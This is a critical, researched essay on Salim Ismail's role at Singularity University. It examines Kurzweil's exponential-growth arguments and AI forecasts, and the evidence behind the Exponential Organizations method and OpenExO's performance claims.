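# Salim Ismail, Singularity University and the spread of exponential thinking about technology

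## How Singularity University was founded, and Ismail's part in it

Singularity University is a school in Silicon Valley that teaches entrepreneurs, managers and officials about technologies, such as artificial intelligence, that its founders believe improve exponentially. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future, and Peter Diamandis, a physician turned promoter of private spaceflight, founded the school in 2008. Salim Ismail, a software entrepreneur born in India and raised in Canada, was its first executive director. He ran it for about two years, then promoted it as its "global ambassador" and turned its teaching into a method for managing companies.

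Singularity University takes its name from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Lecture slides from Oregon State University quote his definition of the singularity, a coming period of technological change so fast and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed", and give his date for it, 2045. In his account, machine intelligence drives the change. TechCrunch's *Maybe There is Hope for Silicon Valley (and the World) After All* (2010) reports that Kurzweil expected computers to match human intelligence by 2029 and go well beyond it afterwards.

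Kurzweil popularised the idea but did not originate it. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", according to a Time magazine article on Kurzweil and his followers. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge forecast that the singularity would come between 2005 and 2030, and *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) stands by those dates. Kurzweil's own case rests on his broader "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technologies keep improving exponentially because new methods replace old ones when progress in the old ones slows. Someone may accept that computing gets cheaper at a steady rate and still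 doubt that machines will redesign themselves beyond human understanding.

### From a book to a meeting at NASA

Diamandis traced the school to his reading of Kurzweil's book, as Pae reported in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009). In 1987 he had helped to start the International Space University, which brings people from many countries and disciplines together to study space, and he imagined something similar for the technologies Kurzweil wrote about. He proposed the idea to Kurzweil over dinner, according to Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?*. They discussed it on a conference panel in 2008, recorded as Diamandis's *The Conception of Singularity University* (2008). Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center at Moffett Field, a few minutes from Google's headquarters, offered a site.

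The founding conference took place at Ames on 20 September 2008. Accounts usually say about 100 people attended, but Nicholas Carr, a technology writer who described the meeting on his blog Rough Type while the school was still secret, put the audience at a "few dozen", not counting the dozen or so speakers. The organisers asked everyone to keep quiet about it. Dharmendra Modha, an IBM researcher who spoke there, posted a short note about the day that soon disappeared from his website.

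Google co-founder Larry Page was among the speakers, and he advised working on the world's biggest problems. The school's stated purpose moved in that direction. Diamandis told the September meeting that the school would guide these technologies "to the best benefit of humanity and its environment", in the wording Carr published. By the public launch in February, the aim was to address "humanity's grand challenges", such as poverty, hunger, disease and energy. Page may not have caused the change, since Diamandis was already ambitious and had spent years running prizes for hard technical feats. But the school kept the newer wording, which gave it a purpose that did not require belief in the singularity.

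Ismail was also at the meeting. He later said that he had not heard of Kurzweil, Diamandis or the singularity before he arrived. Nobody else seems to have confirmed this, and it is the kind of story that suits a speaker, but it fits what he had been doing until then.

Ismail's background was in web start-ups. In 2002 he co-founded PubSub, a service that alerted users when new material on a subject they followed appeared online. Yahoo then hired him to lead Brickhouse, its internal incubator for new products, as ClickZ's *Execs & Accounts for March 16, 2007* (2007) reported. Caterina Fake, a founder of the photo site Flickr, had started Brickhouse. She explained in Search Engine Watch's *Yahoo Puts Addition on Brickhouse* that she was still in charge of strategy while he took over operations. Less than a year after his hiring, he was among the roughly 1,000 people Yahoo laid off in early 2008,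 according to ClickZ's *Some Yahoos Jump, Some Are Pushed as Layoffs Commence*, which misspells his name. He and the engineer Rohit Khare next co-founded Ångströ, a company that gathered news about its users' contacts.

So the founders were hiring an operator who was used to starting small organisations quickly and who, at Yahoo, had run a unit that somebody else had thought up. He seems to have joined some weeks after the meeting. Singularity University's *A most Singular project* (2009), a blog post published on 3 February under the staff byline, is in the first person and evidently his. He wrote that he was "heading up" the school, that he had kept silent about it for two or three months, and that Brickhouse had prepared him for it. That would mean he started around November 2008, when the concept, the name and the NASA connection were already in place.

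### The launch and its backers

Kurzweil publicly announced the school on 3 February 2009 at TED, the annual conference of short talks, then held in Long Beach, California. The launch release, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), had said beforehand that he and Diamandis would unveil the plans together. However, Scientific American's *Singularity University*, published the day after the announcement, credited it to Kurzweil alone, and the talk that TED recorded, *A university for the coming singularity* (2009), is his. Diamandis may have played some other part in the launch.

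Early accounts also overstated NASA's role. The launch release and NASA's own version of it listed Worden among the founders, along with Robert Richards and Michael Simpson of the International Space University. NASA (2009) later added a clarification. Worden had hosted the September conference, and he and his colleagues had advised the founders, but no NASA employee helped run the school or had a financial interest in it. The agency leased the school space in its research park and left its staff free to lecture or enrol there. Gelles (2009), reporting for the Financial Times, took the support of Google and NASA as a sign that Kurzweil's views were gaining mainstream acceptance, but NASA's lease is weak evidence of that.

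The money came from companies and rich individuals. Google was the first "corporate founder" and ePlanet Ventures, a venture capital firm, the second. There were also a dozen "associate founders", including Barney Pell, who had started the search company Powerset, and Georges Harik, an engineer at Google. *Singularity University?* (2009), a blog post of 30 July that reproduces the lists on the school's website, gives the minimum donation as $250,000 for a corporate founder and $100,000 for an associate. If every donor met the minimum, the school opened with at least $1.7 million. Tuition for the summer was $25,000, so 40 students paying full price would have brought in another $1 million.

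The school was not an accredited university, as Gelles noted at the launch. In April, two months before the first students arrived, its staff worked in "a spare one-room office" at Ames, according to *A crash course in emerging technologies* (Gelles, 2009). Gelles called the school "pseudo-academic" and thought its founders wanted an institution to make their most extreme ideas seem respectable.

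### The first summer

The school's first summer course, called the Graduate Studies Program, began in June 2009 and ran for nine weeks. After the opening week, Diamandis reported in The Huffington Post (*Founding of the Singularity University*, 2009) that the class had 40 students from 13 nations. The number of applicants is less certain than the class size. It is usually given as more than 1,000, which would mean that the school took at most one in 25, but Diamandis gave no count in that report, and the launch release came too early to include one. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

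Diamandis wrote that the school had chosen students for academic excellence, a record of entrepreneurship and "big-picture thinking". On its website, the school asked for future chief executives, university presidents and government leaders. The blogger who copied the site's lists thought this was exclusive and proposed a "Singularity Community College" with the same faculty and a fee of $250.

The curriculum had ten tracks. Seven covered science and technology: AI and robotics, computing and networks, biotechnology, nanotechnology, medicine (including the enhancement of healthy people), energy and the environment, and space. The other three covered forecasting; law, ethics and public policy; and starting and financing a company.

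AI was thus one of ten subjects, although the school's name refers to machines overtaking people. Diamandis counted only about half a dozen of the ten fields as growing exponentially. Tracks such as law and finance were meant to help students apply the rest. The AI researchers on the school's list of faculty and advisers ranged from established figures, such as Peter Norvig of Google and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford, to Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a machine with general intelligence.

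The nine-week program had three equal phases, starting with lectures across the tracks and ending with project work. The pace was fast. Diamandis described four hours in which students heard Vint Cerf on the origins of the internet, Ralph Merkle on the basics of nanotechnology and the former astronaut Dan Barry on risk in space exploration. The aim was breadth rather than mastery, so that a biologist, for example, would know enough about robotics to see what a roboticist might offer.

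The project was called "10^9+", or "ten to the ninth plus". Each team had to design a technology, system or programme that could improve the lives of a billion people, then about one person in seven, within ten years. The target ruled out any plan that required adding staff and buildings in proportion to the people served, which pushed students towards software and other things that are cheap to copy. No team could meet or miss the target by the end of August. The first summer produced four team projects, and some students went on to form companies.

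The second session, in 2010, was larger than the first but smaller than planned. Diamandis had expected about 120 students, but the school took 80, from 35 countries, according to Ismail (2010) in *The New York Times explained*. The course now lasted ten weeks. In the first week, experts told students what others had tried, and what had failed, in home energy, clean water, food production and consumer waste. Students spent the whole second half on team projects. Starting with failed attempts was a sensible change, because the school's lecturers mostly presented good news.

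### What Ismail did and what others did

Later accounts credit Ismail with assembling the team and faculty, establishing the curriculum and leading the first programmes. Documents from 2009 and 2010 best support the claim that he led the first programmes. The launch release and the school's website that July list him as executive director, and Diamandis thanked him by that title after the first week. Some press reports had Kurzweil heading the school because he was chancellor, with Diamandis as vice-chancellor, but Ismail was in charge of getting it open. He had roughly seven months, from about November 2008 to June 2009, and the school opened on time.

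Credit for the curriculum is shared more widely. The staff list names two curriculum leads, Amara Angelica and William Marshall, and a vice-president of operations, Susan Fonseca-Klein. In the launch release, Ismail described the curriculum as "first-of-its-kind", designed to show students what is possible now and where technologies might converge. Diamandis says nearly the same sentence in Pae's article from the same week, so the text was evidently prepared and is not evidence of who designed the course. The record indicates that Ismail managed the people who built the curriculum, following a plan that Diamandis had largely taken from the space university.

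The faculty is a similar case. The website listed more than 80 staff, lecturers and advisers in July 2009. Several, including Merkle, Modha, the computer scientist Larry Smarr and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, had spoken at the founding conference before Ismail had the job, so they came through the founders' network. Khare, Ismail's partner at Ångströ, is also on the list and presumably came through him. It is unclear how many of the others Ismail recruited.

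Ismail more visibly shaped how the school explained itself. In June 2010 the New York Times published a long article that focused on the singularity and its believers. Ismail replied on the school's blog that the article was accurate but narrow, and that the core of the programme was global problems. He wrote that technology brings major costs as well as benefits, citing that year's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and that students spent significant time on the risks. He also told sceptics that even if the events the school studied were improbable, their effects would be so large that it would be a mistake to have nowhere to study them. This is a sound argument for studying the subject, but it does not support the claim at the end of the post that accelerating technologies can grow to meet the world's greatest needs, because a small chance of a huge effect is no reason to expect it.

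Ismail signed that post "CEO & Executive Director", which shows that the two titles referred to the same job, although later sources differ on which one he held. He had been called executive director since the launch, and by 2010 he was using both titles.

Ismail stepped down as executive director in October 2010. TechCrunch still gave him that title on the 18th, and INK Talks' *Neil Jacobstein* dates his successor's presidency from the same month. Jacobstein, who ran the AI company Teknowledge, had been on the school's list of advisers since the first summer. He served for a year before Singularity University announced that Rob Nail, a biotechnology entrepreneur and one of its associate founders, would take over as chief executive. Ismail became global ambassador when Jacobstein took charge in late 2010, and began teaching the school's ideas to people who would not spend a summer at Moffett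 Field.

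## What executives were taught about exponential growth and AI

Ismail taught mainly in the Executive Program, the school's paid course for managers, investors and officials. The school first held it in November 2009, a few months after its first summer students had left. Ismail moderated the December 2012 session, which David Rowan reported on for Wired in *On the exponential curve inside Singularity University* (2013). A humanoid robot 60 centimetres tall gave the official welcome. About 80 people had paid up to $12,000 each for seven days at Moffett Field and some 40 lectures.

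The format changed little over the years. The Daily Beast described a later programme with 98 executives from 44 countries, at $14,000 each. It must have taken place between 2015 and 2019, because the article mentions a 2015 interview and places the school on the NASA site, which the school left in 2019. The reporter sat through two days of brisk, funny talks, full of charts, on cryptocurrencies, AI, robotics, 3D printing, health care and nanotechnology. Participants sent in questions by phone, and a large screen ranked them by popularity. Between lectures they could visit a lab where a scientist wearing a headset steered a toy car with the electrical activity of his brain. By 2024 the fee was $14,900 for five days at a hotel, with about 23 sessions and days running from 8am to 9pm, according to Singularity University's *executive program speakers*.

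The pace was too fast for participants to learn robotics, but they could learn one way of thinking about all the subjects, which Ismail presented on a slide.

### Thirty steps and thirty doublings

The slide compares thirty equal steps with thirty doublings. If the unit is a metre, thirty steps cover 30 metres, enough to cross a road, while doubling one metre thirty times gives 2^30, or 1,073,741,824 metres, which is nearly 27 times round the Earth.

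The general formula is x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/T), where x0 is the starting amount, t is the elapsed time and T is the time one doubling takes. Half of the final amount comes from the last doubling. After twenty doublings the total is about a million times the starting amount, but only a tenth of one per cent of what it will be after thirty. A manager who judges a new technology by its first twenty doublings will therefore badly underrate it. Diamandis told the later class that "our brains think in a local and linear fashion", and the slide illustrates this well.

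But it leaves out the doubling time, T. Thirty doublings take 30 years if each takes one year, and nearly 200 years if each takes six and a half, so T matters more than the shape of the curve to a company deciding what to do this decade.

Kurzweil's favourite illustration was the Human Genome Project. In a published talk, Kurzweil (2007) said that halfway through the project's planned 15 years, scientists had finished 1% of the genome, and sceptics took this as proof that the project would fail. But doubling 1% seven times gives 128%, so the project was about seven doublings from the end, and at roughly one doubling a year it finished on time. The arithmetic is right and the sceptics were wrong, but the example suits the method unusually well because the genome has a known length and anyone can count the finished part. Kurzweil was also telling the story after the project had finished, while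 a forecaster at the halfway point had to know that the doubling would continue for another seven years.

### Why Kurzweil expected the doubling to continue

Kurzweil's reason for expecting it to continue is the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil set out in *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). As the school taught it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Computing has long doubled its performance for the price at short intervals, and it will go on doing so.
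2. When one method of computing reaches its limits, a new method takes over.
3. Any field that turns into information technology, as Kurzweil believes medicine is doing, joins the same curve.
4. Society changes at about the pace at which the technology improves.

Kurzweil based his claim about past computing on a chart of 49 machines, from the calculators used in the 1890 US census to the personal computers of 2000. The chart showed how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote, so he thought the growth rate was itself increasing.

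He attributed this to feedback, in which engineers use today's computers to design better ones. In his simplified model, computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to what people know about building computers (W), and W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = cW, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, they grow even faster.

This result depends entirely on the assumptions, which imply that doubling knowledge also doubles the speed at which new knowledge arrives. If discoveries instead get harder as the easy ones run out, so that dW/dt = c√W, knowledge grows only as the square of time and T keeps getting longer. Kurzweil calls his version conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. That may be true, but the equations don't show whether it is.

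In his account, each individual method follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, and then flattens as it nears a limit. An S-curve looks like an exponential for most of its early life. Suppose two devices both start at 1 and at first double every year, but one has a ceiling of a thousand and the other a ceiling of a million. Under the standard S-curve formula, they stand at 31 and 32 after five years. Measurement error would easily hide that difference, so a forecaster could learn almost nothing about the ceiling from five years of nearly perfect doubling. After ten years the devices stand at about 506 and 1,023, and after fifteen at about 970 and 31,700.

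Exponential growth then continues only if the next method arrives in time. Kurzweil counts five methods in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the fifth to run out by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. The four successful transitions are evidence for the pattern, but they all come from one industry, the one anyone would pick to illustrate it. Kurzweil quotes and disputes a more modest explanation from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM. Isaac thought Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was "a set of industry expectations and goals". If he was right, it lasts for as long as companies will pay to meet those goals.

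The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises a related doubt in *The Singularity Is Far*. He grants that Kurzweil knows every exponential flattens eventually, but he sees progress as "a few fragile and improbable victories" rather than the steady march Kurzweil sees.

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He expected supercomputers to reach that figure by 2010, and they reached it slightly late, around 2012. He expected $1,000 of hardware to reach it around 2023. That year, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600, could do about 8 × 10^13 ordinary calculations per second, or between 6 × 10^14 and 7 × 10^14 at the low precision that suits neural networks. Per $1,000, that fell short by a factor of about 400 for ordinary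 calculations and about 50 for low-precision ones. Computing had become far cheaper since 2001, but the yearly doubling had not held, let alone sped up.

Kurzweil's broadest claim is much harder to check. He wrote that the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A rate that doubles every decade gives nearly 15,000 years, and his higher figure allows for the acceleration itself to speed up. But nobody has a unit for a "year of progress", so no observation could confirm either number. The historian Michael Bess thinks the reasoning becomes absurd when taken literally. In *Appendix L*, he starts from Kurzweil's statement that the whole 20th century amounts to 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, that the same amount of progress then takes 14 years, and that it next takes seven. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many would fit in before 2028.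 This objection is less serious than the missing unit, and a little unfair, because with a rate that doubles every decade the intervals shrink more slowly and never reach zero.

### Other technologies, and medicine

Economists and physicists have tested how common exponential improvement is outside computing. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production records for 62 technologies. They tested six formulas by using the earlier part of each record to predict the later part. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each time total production to date doubles, predicted best. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year, did nearly as well.

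Under Moore's law, costs fall over time, while under Wright's law they fall as more units are produced. The two are hard to tell apart because production also tends to grow exponentially. The difference matters to a manager, however, because under Wright's law a technology that nobody buys does not get cheaper.

Farmer and Lafond then asked, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), how far ahead such trends can be trusted. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year brings the technology's average improvement plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The model described the forecast errors for 53 technologies well. Errors grow as forecasts extend further ahead, and they grow faster when the past record is short. Average rates of improvement also differ widely. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 10% a year, halving every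 six and a half years, while the price of coal has shown no lasting fall in more than a century. The school was therefore right that steady exponential improvement is common, but it wrongly suggested that doubling every year or two is normal.

Medicine is the hardest case for the idea that a field starts to improve exponentially once it deals in information, because curing people doesn't behave like computing, even though reading DNA does. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, Kurzweil said that sequencing one base pair cost ten dollars in 1990 and a penny by the time of the interview, which is about ten halvings. In the 2007 talk, he praised torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart disease drug that turns off a single enzyme, as an example of reprogramming biology. The drug had done well in mid-stage trials. A footnote to the published talk records that Pfizer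 stopped developing it in 2006, after too many patients taking it died in the final trials.

He also expected companies to bring a drug to market within five to ten years that would let people eat freely and stay slim by blocking the insulin receptor gene in fat cells, an approach that had worked in animals. No such drug arrived in that time, and the weight-loss drugs that later succeeded work largely by reducing appetite. In both cases researchers knew which enzyme or gene to target but not what would happen in a whole human body over several years, and faster sequencing does little to shorten the time needed to find out.

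### The classroom forecasts

Kurzweil's evidence that society keeps pace with technology is mostly about how fast people adopt new products. He said in the same talk that telephones took 50 years to reach a quarter of the US population and mobile phones took seven. But people can simply buy a phone, and the forecasts executives heard were often about changes that require much more than individual purchases.

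One forecast was that three billion new people would come online by 2020. About 2.5 billion people used the internet in 2012 and about 4.7 billion in 2020, a gain of a little over two billion. Counting from 2010, when about two billion people were online, the gain was closer to 2.7 billion. The forecast was too high but still good, because it got the scale right. It also concerned cheap phones and data, where the school's reasoning is strongest.

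In a class that The Daily Beast visited, Diamandis said that self-driving cars would eliminate all driving deaths within a decade. That decade ends between 2025 and 2029, and the forecast will fail. About 1.2 million people a year die on the world's roads. The speed at which the software improves makes little difference, because the world has well over a billion vehicles and makes roughly 90 million a year. Even if every new vehicle had driven itself perfectly from the day of the lecture, people would still be driving old ones at the deadline.

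He also said that AI would soon surpass the best human doctors and remove all inefficiencies from health care. The claim about doctors is hard to judge because he named no test. AI systems can now outscore doctors on written diagnostic cases, which few people in the room would have expected so soon, but the best doctors also examine patients and operate on them. Health care remains inefficient. Diamandis had combined a forecast about what a machine can do with one about how hospitals, insurers and regulators will behave, and their behavior has little to do with exponential curves.

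This looseness makes any overall score doubtful, because much depends on how generously the scorer reads a vague prediction. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, reports that Kurzweil rated his own past predictions as 86% accurate and that independent estimates are lower.

### Human-level AI by 2029

The forecast with the most at stake was Kurzweil's date of 2029 for machines that match human intelligence. Such machines would need the right software as well as cheap hardware. Kurzweil himself said in 2001 that computing capacity was "necessary but not sufficient".

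Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this part of the case in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed by 2045. They argued that brain science, which Kurzweil was counting on, faced a "complexity brake", with discoveries coming more slowly as they accumulate. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".

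In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay and did not answer the book's arguments. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's basic design must be much simpler than its wiring looks, because the genome that specifies it compresses to only about 50 million bytes. This is a fair reply to the claim that every circuit needs separate study, but it does not show that anyone would find the simple design by 2029.

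Progress in AI did not have to wait for brain science. Engineers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, which is closest to the option of building from scratch. The brake that Allen and Greaves described may well be real, but it applied to an approach that AI development did not follow. Kurzweil was also partly wrong about the approach. In 2001 he thought that copying the brain was the most promising way to get the software, and he expected microscopic robots to be scanning brains from the inside by 2030. But he also wrote that computers would learn to read by themselves and could then be given all the world's literature, which is much closer to what happened.

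Opinion has moved a long way towards Kurzweil's forecast of 2029. In *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, Diamandis (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari now calls that forecast "so conservative". Measurements are a better guide, because Harari is not an AI researcher and Diamandis is not neutral about Kurzweil.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In November 2026 it reported that this "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. This is the kind of exponential improvement the executives heard about, and it is much faster than Kurzweil's yearly doubling.

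The growth in METR's time horizon makes human-level AI by 2029 a reasonable forecast, but not a certain one. METR's tasks are largely software work with answers that evaluators can check, and the 27-hour figure assumes success only half the time, which is less than most employers would want. The projection is also very sensitive to the doubling time. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 33,000 hours, about 17 years of full-time work, by the end of 2029. If the doubling time lengthens to nine months, it will reach about 470 hours, or 12 working weeks.

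Hardware growth has slowed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. Chip supply and the abilities of models can grow at quite different rates, at least for a while, because better training methods also improve models and chips already sold stay in use. Epoch AI's figure also depends on how much companies spend. If buyers double their orders, the total doubles even if chips get no cheaper or faster, so the figure cannot confirm the law of accelerating returns, which is about what a fixed sum of money will buy.

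## How the ideas reached companies

Managers returning from the Executive Program had to convince colleagues who had not heard the lectures. In 2013 the school started the Innovation Partnership Program, which took in several leaders from each company together. It ran the program with the consulting firm Deloitte and Diamandis's prize foundation, XPRIZE, and planned for 30 companies to send three executives each.

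The first meeting took place over four days at NASA Ames in March 2013. Singularity University (2013) counted more than 60 executives from 30 companies, including Google, Shell, Qualcomm, Hershey and Sprint. They heard about AI, robotics, sensors and 3D printing, and about using prizes and crowdsourcing to get ideas from outside their companies. A place cost at least $250,000, according to Engadget's *X Prize Innovation Partnership Program gets official, lets companies bankroll breakthroughs*. The school and XPRIZE also agreed to refer clients to Deloitte for advice on innovation, so Deloitte stood to gain business if the meeting left executives worried.

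Ismail said that 75% of the executives had known nothing about these technologies beforehand, and that after four days all of them expected the technologies to transform their business within five years. The speakers seem to have been persuasive, but the executives gave their opinions at the end of the event, when agreement is easiest, so we can't tell from their answers whether they were right or did anything afterwards. Ismail also had no comparison group. Companies that pay $250,000 to hear about disruption probably send people who already half believe in it, and similar executives who didn't attend might have given the same answer. Five years later, in March 2018, Hershey still made most of its money from chocolate and Shell from oil and gas.

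### The argument of *Exponential Organizations*

Ismail reached far more managers with *Exponential Organizations* (2014), which he wrote with Michael Malone, a technology journalist, and Yuri van Geest, who promoted the school in the Netherlands. They define an exponential organization as a company whose output or impact is at least ten times that of its peers because of how it is organised and the technologies it uses. They never settle how to measure output or impact, and the choice matters because a company can have ten times as many users per employee as its rivals and still lose money on each user.

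The book *Exponential Organizations* looks for traits that such companies share. Its sample included the 100 fastest-growing start-ups of the previous six years, according to a review of the same title (Diana, 2015). The book concludes that every exponential organization has a "massive transformative purpose", an aim large enough to attract people from outside the company, such as Google's aim to organise the world's information. It adds ten attributes, five for drawing on outside resources (SCALE) and five for running the company itself (IDEAS).

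| Attribute | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **S**taff on demand | Hires outside workers as it needs them | Uber's drivers |
| **C**ommunity and crowd | Gets work and ideas from users | Amazon's customers write its product reviews |
| **A**lgorithms | Automates analysis and decisions | Costco uses machine learning to cut stock and waste |
| **L**everaged assets | Rents or shares equipment | A start-up rents Amazon's servers |
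| **E**ngagement | Uses games, ratings and prizes to involve outsiders | XPRIZE offers prize money for technical feats |
| **I**nterfaces | Sorts and routes what outsiders supply | Uber's app matches drivers with passengers |
| **D**ashboards | Shows staff the key figures as they change | Amazon's managers follow experiments in daily reports |
| **E**xperiments | Tests many ideas cheaply | An Amazon manager who refuses a proposal must explain why in four pages |
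| **A**utonomy | Lets small teams organise themselves | Staff at the games company Valve choose their own projects |
| **S**ocial technologies | Gives staff shared tools for working together | Colleagues edit one online document |

AI comes under algorithms, so it is one attribute in ten, much as it was one subject in ten in the school's first summer.

Much of this is sensible advice, but studying only successful companies can't show that these attributes caused their success. If 90% of successful start-ups rent their servers and 90% of failed ones do too, renting servers doesn't explain why some succeed. Funding is another possible explanation. Bridgespan (2016), which advises nonprofits, pointed out that investors put billions into companies like these and that charities hoping to copy them have no such source of capital.

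### Kodak and Instagram

The book's best-known comparison is between Kodak, which once had about 145,000 employees and filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, and Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion three months later.

Ismail and his co-authors compare film and digital photography by the cost of one more picture. A film picture cost about a dollar, including processing, so people took few. With a digital camera, the next picture costs almost nothing, and software can copy, edit and sort it. Kodak therefore faced changes in cameras, film, processing and shops at once. This explains well why the film business collapsed.

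The contrast between Kodak and Instagram poorly explains what Kodak got wrong. A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, and in 2005 the company sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. Its managers had seen the technology coming, but digital cameras earned much less than film. Instagram did not take Kodak's customers either, since it launched in October 2010, after film sales had been falling for about a decade. Fujifilm, Kodak's main rival, survived by using its knowledge of chemistry to make products such as films for flat screens, and it kept its laboratories and factories.

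The headcounts are also misleading, because Instagram's 13 people depended on the thousands who made phones and ran Amazon's data centres. The authors could fairly reply that this is what they mean by leveraged assets, and the case shows how few people a software company needs. But the $1 billion was the price one buyer paid for a company with no revenue, while Kodak had earned profits for most of a century.

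*Exponential Organizations* gives weak evidence that experts underestimate exponential growth. It cites the investor Vinod Khosla, who found that analysts had forecast mobile phone growth of 16% in 2002, 14% in 2004, 12% in 2006 and 10% in 2008, and that the industry doubled within two years of each forecast. The 16%, at least, is a yearly rate, but the book compares it with growth over two years. Four doublings would also mean 16-fold growth by 2010, whereas mobile subscriptions worldwide rose from about 1.2 billion to 5.3 billion, or roughly 21% a year, and phone sales grew more slowly. The analysts were too cautious, but by much less than the book suggests.

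### Do high-scoring companies do better?

Diamandis replaced van Geest as co-author for the second edition (2023), which added performance data from OpenExO, the company Ismail co-founded to sell the method. In early 2015, members of OpenExO's community worked with Hult International Business School to score the 100 largest US companies on Fortune's 2014 list, using 21 questions about the purpose and the ten attributes. In OpenExO's *Being an Exponential Organization* (2022), Ismail and Chander Nagpal compared the ten highest scorers with the ten lowest from 2014 to 2021. They reported "40x higher shareholder returns" and 2.6 times better revenue growth for the top ten.

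These two numbers come from different calculations. The 40 is one growth rate divided by another, 24.0% a year against 0.6%. If the bottom ten had grown by 0.1% a year, the same top ten would have looked 240 times better. The 2.6 for revenue matches a comparison of how large the two groups had become by the end. Applying both methods to both measures gives very different pictures:

| Measure | Top ten, yearly growth | Bottom ten, yearly growth | Ratio of growth rates | Ratio of growth over the whole period |
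|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value, April 2014 to December 2021 | 24.0% | 0.6% | **40** | about 5 |
| Revenue, 2013 to 2021 | 13.04% | 0.14% | about 93 | **2.6** |

OpenExO published the figures in bold. A fivefold difference in market value is still large, but market value isn't the same as shareholder returns, since it leaves out dividends and rises when a company issues new shares.

Ismail and Nagpal credit the top ten's growth to Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent. The median company in the group grew by 13.6% a year, compared with 12.9% for the S&P 500, so a typical high scorer did about as well as the market. OpenExO also acknowledges that the authors had taken the attributes from Google, Amazon and Apple. These companies could therefore be expected to score well, and they were already famous successes when they were scored.

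The bottom ten had problems unrelated to their organisation. Several, such as Valero, Phillips 66 and Plains GP Holdings, were in oil and gas, and the period starts just before the oil price collapsed. Another was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, which the US government had controlled since 2008. Ismail and Nagpal deny that industry explains the gap, and point out that ExxonMobil scored a little higher than Valero and Phillips 66 and earned better margins. But ExxonMobil pumps oil as well as refining it, so its business is partly different.

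Ismail presented the scores on the television channel CNBC in June 2015, when most of the study period was still ahead, so they were a real forecast, which few business books offer. The study was right to rate Microsoft highly. But it also put General Electric in the top ten, and General Electric lost $35 billion over seven years. Costco scored only 32.0, against Walmart's 42.7, but then grew much faster. Ismail and Nagpal explain these results by saying that General Electric lost its exponential attributes after 2015 and that Costco acquired them. If they can revise a score once they know how a company did, no result can count against the method.

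The second edition also includes a sample of 100 companies that 160 OpenExO experts picked for their high scores. According to OpenExO's *The ExO Top 100*, the companies' valuations had grown by an average of 26% a year over the previous eight years, twice the rate of the S&P 500. The experts chose the companies and then looked back at their growth, so this is much weaker evidence than the Fortune 100 comparison.

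An academic journal has published the Fortune 100 study, with the same headline figures, as Kristóf and Nagpal's *How exponential organizations outcompete(d) their traditional counterparts (in the past eight years)?* (2024). Nagpal is an OpenExO coach and trainer, according to OpenExO's *Breakthrough data applying the ExO model 40x*, so the study isn't independent. A fairer test would have outsiders score companies without knowing their names, then compare each with rivals in its industry.

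### What OpenExO sells, and its advice on AI

OpenExO has since stretched the claim further on the sales page for its coaching programme. It presents the figure of 40 as a comparison with the S&P 500, but in its own study the top ten's market value grew less than twice as fast as that index. It also presents the 6.8-fold gap in profitability between the top and bottom ten as an improvement "within 3 years".

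The coaching costs $720 a month or $7,171 a year, and OpenExO aims it at companies with at least $500,000 in revenue and ideally fewer than 50 people. OpenExO's *Choose Your Path to Exponential Growth* also lists a free membership, a $100 workshop with Ismail and a certificate for consultants. Ismail's slides for chief executives, *The Organizational Singularity* (2026), list 45,305 community members, 690 certified consultants and fewer than 15 core staff, which is consistent with OpenExO's own advice on community and staff.

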